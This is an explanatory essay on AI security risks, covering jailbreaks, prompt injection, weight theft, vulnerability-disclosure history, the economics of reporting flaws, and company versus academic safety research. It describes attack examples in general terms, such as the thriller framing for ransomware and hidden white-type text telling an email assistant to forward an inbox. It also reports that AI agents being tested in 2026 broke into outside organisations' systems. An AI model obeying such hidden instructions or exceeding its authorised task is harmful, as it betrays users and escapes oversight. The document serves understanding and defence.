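# Companies, governments and independent researchers in finding and fixing AI security risks

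## What are AI security risks, and who looks for them?

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with artificial intelligence. Its risks are that someone will attack or steal an AI system, that someone will use one to attack others, and that an AI system will enter computers without authorisation. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, which a few companies build, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those companies hold the models, the computing power that runs them and the records of how people use them. Governments hold classified knowledge about attackers and can make law. University researchers, security firms and non-profit evaluators have few of these resources or powers, and look for flaws from outside or by invitation. A flaw is a weakness in ordinary software or an AI model that lets someone do what its maker meant to prevent.

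### Three kinds of risk

The most familiar attack on an AI system is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a company uses to try to stop misuse. For example, a user who asks for working ransomware and is refused might get the same code by asking for it as a prop in a thriller. Third parties can also attack through the web pages, documents and emails that models read for their users. Models do not reliably separate the text they should process from instructions they should follow, so an attacker can hide instructions in that text. A line in white type at the foot of an email, for instance, might tell an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Attackers may also try to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without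 the company's filters and monitoring.

Attackers also use AI against ordinary targets. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony given to a US House subcommittee in June, describes groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that had used AI agents (models that carry out long chains of actions with software tools) to scout targets, break in, move through networks and copy data out. It also describes criminals of modest skill who were making money from ransomware that AI had written. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this is the industry's account.

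An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It may use its tools to pursue its goal in ways its operators never authorised. In 2026, for example, agents that AI companies were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations.

These risks overlap in practice. People often jailbreak a model to attack something else with it, and a hidden instruction can push an agent well outside its permitted task. It is still useful to distinguish the risks, because different people are in a position to notice each one. Anyone with an account can stumble on a jailbreak. The theft of a model's weights leaves traces in the developer's network, and an agent's break-in shows up in the logs of the company that ran the agent and, with luck, in the victim's logs.

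### The life of a flaw

Computer security had a routine for handling flaws long before AI models became a concern. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such cases since 1988, and its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts its stages from an international standard. A researcher might discover that an overlong file name crashes a program and lets her run her own code on the machine. She checks that the trick works repeatedly and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer. An analyst at the vendor reproduces the fault and ranks it against other reports. Engineers write a patch and test it, ideally on every version still in use, which is one good reason repairs take time. The vendor and the researcher then publish the flaw along with the fix.

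The older edition of the CERT/CC guide adds a stage after publication called deployment, when users install the patch. Attackers also read the published notices, so users who delay are in more danger after publication than before.

This practice of reporting a flaw privately and then publishing it by agreement is called coordinated disclosure, and it took years of argument to reach. In the 1990s many researchers practised full disclosure. They posted everything they knew about a flaw, sometimes with working attack code, to public mailing lists such as BugTraq, so the vendor learned of it at the same time as everyone else. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay criticising full disclosure as "information anarchy". According to Smith's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Culp argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the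 details to themselves and stopped arming hackers.

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued the opposite in *Debating Full Disclosure*. He conceded that publication informs criminals at the same time as users, unless the criminals already knew, but held that the benefits usually far outweigh this harm. Secrecy, he argued, deprives customers of the information they need to judge their own risk and press vendors to act. SC Media's *The politics of vulnerabilities* pointed out at the time that both sides were also arguing in their own interest, since researchers gain from publishing and vendors gain from silence.

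Early attempts to settle the dispute over disclosure went badly. Microsoft announced a consortium on disclosure, and in February 2002 two researchers, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, proposed a common set of rules. SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure* called the consortium a "black hole" and said the rules met a tepid reception because communities were divided and lacked consensus.

Researchers and vendors eventually settled on a compromise about when to publish flaws. Under "responsible disclosure", as Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* defined it, the researcher tells the vendor privately and reveals full details when the fix appears or later. That protects users while the vendor works, but a vendor that never finishes can keep the researcher quiet indefinitely. A deadline, often 90 days, prevents this. It gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, which will become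 public whether or not a patch is ready. The later name, "coordinated disclosure", dropped the suggestion that a researcher who publishes early is irresponsible.

Some vendors pay for reports through bug bounties, which the software trade group BSA defines as formal incentive programmes for people who find and report flaws in a vendor's products. Netscape ran an early one in 1995. Microsoft began paying for reports in 2013, after one of its managers had asked researchers for silence in 2001. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats a bounty programme as a sign that a vendor is mature, though HackerOne sells such programmes. Bounties also give vendors back some control over when flaws are made public. According to BSA, the terms typically forbid publication until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy, however long that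 takes.

Coordinated disclosure is now nearly standard practice. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* recommends it for most open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Government advice that CPO Magazine covered in 2026 explains to organisations how to write a disclosure policy and where to find outside help with it, as they expect attackers with AI tools to find flaws at "machine speed".

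### Why model flaws fit the routine badly

The routine depends on someone being able to reproduce a fault exactly and then remove it, and often neither is possible with a jailbreak. The file name in the earlier example crashes the program every time, but a jailbreak may work on three tries out of ten, and may stop working, or start again, when the company updates its model. Meserole describes failures in models as probabilistic, hard to predict, and of a kind that traditional security methods "were never designed to handle". To verify a report, the company has to run the prompt many times and count how often it works.

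Repair is harder still, because there is seldom a faulty line of code to correct. The company can train the model further or add a filter, but neither covers a precisely defined set of prompts. A new wording may get through, and a stricter filter will also block harmless requests, including those from computer security professionals. Even if a filter stops a certain trick 99 times in 100, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The UK government judged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that safeguards at the time could not stop determined attackers from misusing AI systems.

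The model itself is hard to repair precisely, so part of the remedy is to secure what surrounds it. Meserole points out that firm, predictable controls are possible on the computer an agent runs in and on the tools it can reach. He singles out a dangerous combination, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send messages out. The email assistant in the example above has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent the hidden line of white type from making the assistant send the inbox to a stranger, but would also make the assistant less useful.

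Installing a fix can be easier for an AI model than for ordinary software, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can change a filter for every user at once. But if the company has released the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, no one can ever withdraw the model, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

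The same trick may also work on several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search on freely available models to find strings of near-gibberish that made the models comply with forbidden requests when added to the end. Some of those strings also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google and, less often, Anthropic, although the search had not used those systems. Ordinary software products that contain the same component can also share a flaw, but one patch can often fix them all, whereas each AI company has to find its own remedy. If a flaw is published as soon as the fastest company has fixed it, the other companies' models are left exposed. The Frontier Model Forum's six members have a voluntary agreement to tell one another about flaws and threats specific to advanced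 models, but it does not cover developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

### From research papers to company teams

Work on model flaws grew out of image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. The altered pictures, which became known as adversarial examples, often fooled other networks that had been trained differently. Through the 2010s, researchers in universities and company laboratories published hundreds of attacks and defences. They published openly and immediately, which was usually acceptable because the typical target was a laboratory classifier with no customers and no vendor to warn.

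Commercial AI products changed who looks for security risks. In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside specialists to attack the model. AI companies now find and fix flaws in their own models, and use those models to look for flaws in other people's software.

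Outside those companies, security firms attack systems for a fee and defend customers against intruders. Universities still publish new attacks and build tests that others use to measure models. Meserole cites a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Later that summer, Google announced that its own agent, Big Sleep, had found about 20. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, belong to neither a company nor a government. They test models or examine a company's practices, usually with access that the company chooses to grant.

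### The government institutes

Governments joined this work late. The UK announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and had turned it into the AI Safety Institute by November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these changes in detail. The UK government said it founded the institute because only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced systems, most of the testing took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. The institute would run its own tests, but it was not a regulator and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

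The United States announced its counterpart during the UK's AI safety summit that month. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the body would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group the three as a first wave of technical bodies inside government that focus on safety testing and have no regulatory powers.

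The British and American institutes have since changed their names. The UK's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. The institute tests leading models before and after their release, advises officials and funds research on remedies.

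The American change went further. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also took on the more competitive duties of assessing rivals' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and resisting what Washington regards as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

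In the autumn of 2026, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

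CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, announced an AI security centre in September 2023, as Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and it serves national security systems and the companies that supply the military. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the centre's subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That covers attacks on AI and perhaps agents that misbehave, but hardly criminals who use a model to break into a hospital's network. Much of that problem falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, helps to protect critical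 infrastructure such as power and water, and keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting.

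## Why is so much of the work done inside companies?

Government institutes for testing AI are recent and small, so most research on the safety of frontier models has come from universities and the companies that build the models. Universities publish more papers, but companies' papers get far more attention. Companies also do work that never becomes a paper, using models and records that outsiders cannot inspect.

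### Papers and citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public database, and the researchers added work that Anthropic and OpenAI post only on their own websites. They used a keyword search and a language model to pick out papers on "safety and reliability", a category wider than security that includes bias, policy and much else as well as attacks on models and the theft of weights.

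The search produced 1,178 safety papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Since many papers have authors at several institutions, the researchers also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the companies wrote 255 of 693 safety papers, or 37%. Safety made up 16% of the companies' published work on generative AI and 12% of the universities'.

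The companies are much further ahead in citations. Across all generative AI research in the sample, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. Choice of topic does not explain the gap, because when Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic in a regression, a company paper still had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for a university paper.

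Citations measure attention, though, and a paper about a model that millions of people use will get attention for that reason alone. Strauss and colleagues also concede that universities often work out the basic ideas that companies later refine. The 37% figure is not industry's share of the world's safety research, because the sample includes only some universities. A gap in the data also left out one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

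The count leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model, and, more seriously, all unpublished work. Published output seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons why work goes unpublished. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which gives a company reason to hide it from competitors. A paper on how to resist jailbreaks may help attackers get round the defence. Some researchers never find the time to write up their results. Companies therefore probably do more of the work than the counts suggest, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

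### Weights and unreleased models

Universities have almost stopped making leading models of their own. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92%. Academia alone produced one, and the two jointly produced five more. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects notable models by hand using criteria such as performance and citations, so they cover only the top of the field.

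Outsiders can still study a company's model, but their access is usually limited. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an API, a connection over which other people's programs send prompts and receive answers. Researchers can use an API to look for jailbreaks, but not to inspect the weights or remove the filters to see what the model would do without them. The people who found the near-gibberish jailbreaks of 2023 searched for them using freely available models, because their method had to track how each change to a prompt altered the calculations inside the model. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, which makes it hard to trace the source of a weakness.

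Disclosure has also worsened by another measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they reveal about their models. Stanford HAI found that scores rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, but that companies then became less transparent.

Companies also have access to their models before outsiders do. Delaney and colleagues suggest testing future models for dangerous abilities at several points during training, and only the developer can run such tests or let someone else run them. The developer can also use an unreleased model as a research assistant months before anyone at a university can. Companies sometimes give outsiders early access, but they choose who gets it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for instance, gave selected organisations an unreleased model for finding software flaws.

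### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than any university has, and companies have carried out the largest training runs on record. The world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Stanford HAI estimates that it now equals 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and attributes the growth to new data centres at the largest cloud companies and to demand for training and running frontier models. The US testing centre's budget of $10 million a year can buy very little of this capacity.

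But much research does not need it. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), one researcher says that a typical computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Small models have also improved. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is almost 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4 and comes close to it on several benchmarks. An academic can test an attack or a defence on a model of that size cheaply. But the result may not hold for the largest models, and checking it on their weights requires a company's permission and usually its computers.

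### Pay and hiring

Companies can generally pay researchers much more than universities can, and they offer the models and computers that researchers in this field want to work with. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) say that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories because of engineering talent, data and computing power. Their opening example is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two researchers at Google DeepMind.

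Safety research helps companies compete with one another for staff. Delaney and colleagues point out that few customers will notice progress in interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers. Engineers will notice, and may prefer to work for the company that made the progress. This gives a company some reason to publish results it could have kept private.

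Strauss and colleagues observe that academics constantly leave for company laboratories and come back, although the two groups write surprisingly few papers together. More researchers may also have begun to choose academia recently. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a third party's summary of the Stanford survey, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia rather than industry. This evidence is second-hand, covers only two years, and concerns people at the start of their careers, who do not have experience of running a frontier model.

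### The logs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what people ask, how the model answers and which requests its safeguards block. A university with its own frontier model would still lack these records because it wouldn't have the customers. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the company has its internal incident reports and test results, too. Outside researchers have to rely on incidents reported in the press and on a few public collections of conversations that are old or heavily summarised.

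The logs matter for security because they may be the only place where anyone can see that an attacker used AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Two months later it announced that the group had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to break into other organisations' systems "without substantial human intervention". It said the targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work.

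A victim of such a campaign might find an intruder in its network, but it would have much more trouble discovering that a model was choosing the intruder's next step, or that the same group was inside a bank on another continent. Anthropic could see both because the attackers had to send their instructions through its servers.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check its account, and security specialists soon complained about that. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, that help others recognise the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could do what Anthropic described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report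 "90% Flex 10% Value".

The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that, because the indicators were missing, an organisation that suspected a break-in could not tell whether it was part of this campaign. There was a precedent for publishing them, since CISA and its foreign partners had recently released detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage operation.

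Others doubted the attribution to China. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reproduces a post in which Claude, given the report, answered that it contained no evidence for the attribution. This shows only that Anthropic did not publish its evidence. The company stood by the report but had not answered its critics when IBTimes UK wrote. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical details and got no reply, according to a copy of its article on Digitpatrox.

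Readers had to take Anthropic's word for the central claims, including the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. This does not show that the campaign didn't happen, and a company may have good reasons to give indicators privately to victims and investigators. Some critics saw the disclosure as advertising, though admitting that spies have used a product is an odd way to promote it.

Companies do not see all use of their models either. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered people who used the company's app but not businesses that connected through the API. Companies also have no logs from people who download a model's weights and run it themselves.

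### What companies study and what they leave

Companies choose their own research, so concentrating the work inside them affects which questions get answered as well as who answers them. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into eleven kinds. Because many results stay unpublished, they also considered how each kind of work would benefit a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products, and then made tentative predictions.

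| Kind of research | Papers | Main reason to do it or leave it | Expectation in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes products more helpful | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts engineers and may help to improve models | No large fall |
| Robustness, including resistance to jailbreaks | 10 | Opens markets where mistakes are costly | No large fall |
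| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Satisfies regulators | No large fall |
| Tendency of models to seek power | 3 | Remedies may make agents less useful | Some growth |
| Honesty of models | 3 | Makes products more reliable | Some growth |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Pays off late, if ever | Little growth |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law | Some growth |
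| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | Risks bad publicity and lawsuits | Little growth |
| Safety of several AI systems together | 0 | Blame for failures is hard to assign | Little growth |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | No strong reason either way | Some growth |

A misaligned model is one inclined to act in ways its developer does not want. Researchers can build one on purpose to test whether their remedies work, but this can leave the company with a written record that it knew of a danger. A court might later treat that record as a sign of negligence.

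Robustness is the kind of research closest to security, and Delaney and colleagues thought it especially likely to go unpublished because describing a defence helps attackers. A later count by Strauss and colleagues indirectly supports this, since they found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database. Companies certainly work on their filters, so the low count probably reflects what they publish more than what they do.

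Tests of dangerous abilities have a different problem. Companies have reason to develop them because regulators increasingly ask for them and because a company that writes a test can influence how hard it is. Having companies write the tests is sometimes harmless or even helpful, as when their engineers know technical details that an outsider would miss, but it may also lead to tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that outside firms may also be tempted to make tests easy if companies prefer to hire lenient testers. They recommend that governments and charities fund this work regardless of how much companies already do.

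Strauss and colleagues' count runs eight months beyond theirs, so it partly checks the predictions. Company work on alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and on testing continued to accelerate. Research on the safety of agents was notably absent despite the boom in products that use them, which fits the low expectations for work on several AI systems together. Usefulness also seems to influence what companies study, since customers notice when a model makes things up. The universities published about two and a half papers on generative AI for every company paper, but on hallucinations, coding errors and other failures of accuracy they published 28 papers to the companies' 24.

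The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Bo and colleagues write that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had "until very recently" concentrated on what models can do, and they cite newer company studies of how people use them. Delaney and colleagues excluded products already in use from their analysis and made no prediction about such studies. They did expect companies to take more interest in power-seeking once AI systems showed signs of it. The break-ins that companies' own agents committed in 2026 are arguably close to such signs, and they give the companies a pressing reason to study how agents overstep their instructions. It would take a new count to tell whether published work on control or on removing dangerous knowledge has grown as predicted.

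Strauss and colleagues think money is only part of the explanation. They also blame a school of thought, influential in company laboratories, that worries mainly about a model causing a catastrophe by acting on its own. They think this draws attention to the model and away from the product and its users. They may well be right, but counting papers cannot show why people wrote them.

### How researchers regard industry's work

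Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They mainly asked why the field so rarely uses studies with human participants, but the role of companies also came up. The interviewees valued companies' resources, above all their skilled researchers and data from large-scale real use, but several distrusted how companies use them. A policy manager at a European non-profit complained that companies have business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust", and that people believe them because the laboratories are supposed to have the best scientists.

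An academic who works on governance concluded that companies doing risky research ought to behave more like universities. Another interviewee, a student, suspected that many people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional academia and think little of the good research has come from it. There was also a complaint that published accounts of red-teaming often describe a successful attack so briefly that nobody else can reproduce it or learn from it.

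This view comes mostly from people outside companies. About 71% of survey respondents worked in academia, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The interviewees were also probably already interested in research with human participants, which companies had done little of until recently. The study is good evidence that outsiders doubt company research, but it cannot show how often those doubts are justified.

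### What universities still do best

Chesterman and Loy argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should not try. In their view, universities should instead judge the quality of research, track where results come from and whether others can reproduce them, and act as a counterweight to private interests. Both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they have a stake in universities having a role. Still, their argument fits security fairly well, because a university has no model to protect. Its researchers can try one attack on several companies' products and publish all the failures, as the team behind the 2023 jailbreaks did, whereas a company that reports a competitor's flaw invites questions about its motives.

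Interpretability suits universities too. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve its methods on models well below the largest size, and that the results make publishable papers, which academic careers require. Universities also pay more attention to some harms that companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues found 53 papers on misinformation, a category that included spam and phishing, from the six universities and 8 from the five companies. But all the high-risk uses and harms they searched for made up only 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'.

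Studies of people may be the clearest case. Testing whether an AI assistant makes office workers easier to deceive requires an experiment on office workers. Universities have ethics committees to approve such experiments, but non-profits and companies often do not. This is partly why the policy manager who distrusted company research pays for student fellowships, so that the studies take place in a university. Such work is slow and expensive compared with most research in the field. Another of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had fully planned a study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

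## What reasons does each party have to report a flaw or keep it quiet?

A company that finds a flaw in its own model can repair it, report it, do both or do neither. Because the company holds the model and the logs, outsiders may never learn that it found the flaw. Economists developed much of the theory of such decisions long before anyone sold AI models, using examples such as bank fraud and used cars.

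### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review, Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Failure is especially likely when the person guarding a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. In the United States, a bank had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure and that anyone who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud than American banks, apparently because their staff grew careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

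An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or company making a decision. Suppose that finding and fixing a model's flaws would cost its developer $5 million and prevent $20 million of damage, $3 million of it to the developer and $17 million to hospitals and other victims of hackers. The work is worth $15 million more than it costs, but the developer would spend $5 million to save itself $3 million. Anderson and Moore cite a similar observation by the economist Hal Varian that people might pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website.

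Legal theorists would assign liability to whoever can best manage the risk, but software vendors had mostly passed it on to others. Customers also rewarded new features and early release. In many markets it was therefore rational for vendors to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", as Anderson and Moore put it.

When several companies' efforts affect the same risk, each company's incentives depend on how those efforts combine. Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian in which, if security depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain for its money does the work and the rest free-ride. If security depends on the weakest effort, the least motivated party determines how secure everyone is. AI companies face both situations. A good public method for testing models helps all of them, so each has some reason to let another pay for it. If a careful company's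 model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can try a careless company's model.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a company has found a flaw, and disclosing it would cost $10 million through lost customers, bad press and time spent answering questions. Keeping quiet would cost nothing if nobody found out, but $40 million if somebody exposed both the flaw and the silence. Silence is therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. A company that puts the chance at 15% expects silence to cost $6 million, which is $4 million less than disclosure.

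Whistleblowers and outside testers raise the chance that a flaw will be exposed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hacker or a journalist will reveal it. If an outside tester also has a 10% chance of finding it and an employee has a 10% chance of going public, each acting independently, the chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The company then expects to lose slightly less by disclosing the flaw than by keeping quiet.

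Penalties and legal protection change the costs, and with them the threshold.

| Change | Cost of owning up | Cost of exposure | Silence is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Fine of 60 for hiding a flaw | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Fine of 20 for having a flaw, reported or not | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Legal protection that halves the cost of reporting | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |

Fining a company simply for having a flaw discourages it from reporting the flaw, because reporting guarantees a fine that it might avoid by keeping quiet.

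AI has probably made flaws in ordinary software more likely to become public, since more people now find the same ones. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in April 2026 that let anyone buy from an online shop for free. The vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If each of the ten others had a 5% chance of going public, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 40%. Many people can also come across the same jailbreak, but outsiders can't come across something that happened inside a company while it was training an unreleased model, so exposure there depends much more on employees and invited testers.

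A company may also have a good reason to keep quiet for a while, since this can protect users until they have a fix. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit one flaw, which an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its publication, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports. Some researchers have doubted whether publishing flaws is worthwhile. Anderson and Moore recount Eric Rescorla's argument that, in software with very many hidden flaws, removing one hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Since attackers learn from notices and patches, he thought disclosure made sense only where others would probably find the same flaw.

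Later research favoured disclosure. Andy Ozment found that people were likely to rediscover flaws in the operating system FreeBSD. Another study found that publishing flaws made vendors produce fixes faster. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. The events of 2026 make long secrecy even harder to defend. The Decoder describes a researcher who agreed to withhold a Linux flaw for five days while distributors prepared their patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it.

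### Reading silence as bad news

Customers may well draw conclusions from silence, though the example has so far assumed that they don't. The starting point for analyzing this is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, which Anderson and Moore apply to software. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers likewise can't tell which products are secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to provide it.

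In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how sellers who can prove the quality of their goods might escape this trap. Suppose an inspector has given every company's model a security score from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly. A company may publish or hide its score but cannot lie about it. If all the companies hide their scores, customers will assume 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then work out that the silent companies average 25, so a company with 40 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and it makes companies disclose without any law requiring them to.

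Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose only 500 of 1,000 companies have had the inspection, and customers can't tell which. The 500 untested companies average 50, so companies with bad scores can hide among them. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 41, and the roughly 207 tested companies below that keep quiet. They average about 21, but customers judge them by the average of the whole silent group, which is about 41, so a company with a score of 20 does far better by hiding it.

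AI security looks more like Dye's case than Grossman's and Milgrom's. Nobody can prove that a model has no jailbreaks, and Anderson and Moore point out that vendors themselves often don't know how secure their software is. If a company doesn't say how well its model resists an attack, customers can't tell whether it tested the model and got a bad result or never tested it. An independent evaluator could therefore help by confirming which tests a company had run, even without publishing the results, because customers could then infer that any results the company withheld were bad.

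### Reasons not to look

A company may prefer not to look for flaws if ignorance is a good excuse. If the same flaw has a 30% chance of being exposed, a company that knows about it will report it, because silence would cost 12 on average and reporting costs 10. A company that never looked can truthfully plead ignorance, so exposure might cost it only 15, for an expected cost of 4.5. It also saves the cost of the search.

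Raising the fine for hiding known flaws does not help here, because a company that has not looked for flaws knows of none to hide. If exposure cost 40 whether or not the company knew of the flaw, ignorance would cost 12 on average, and a cheap search would be worthwhile. A law could make ignorance costly by requiring certain tests and punishing companies that skip them, but companies may then choose tests that find little.

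Delaney and colleagues worry that studying deliberately misaligned models might leave a written record for a court to use, which is one example of the incentive to stay ignorant. Companies do look for flaws, sometimes hard, because attackers may find them anyway and large customers ask for evidence. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest where outsiders have little chance of finding a flaw and it would mainly hurt people with no ties to the company.

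### Developers

A developer that reports a flaw in its own model risks its reputation and its customers. A business that has built a product on the model may switch to a competitor, or it may decide that a supplier that reports problems promptly is the safer choice. Which reaction is more common largely determines how much the developer loses by reporting the flaw.

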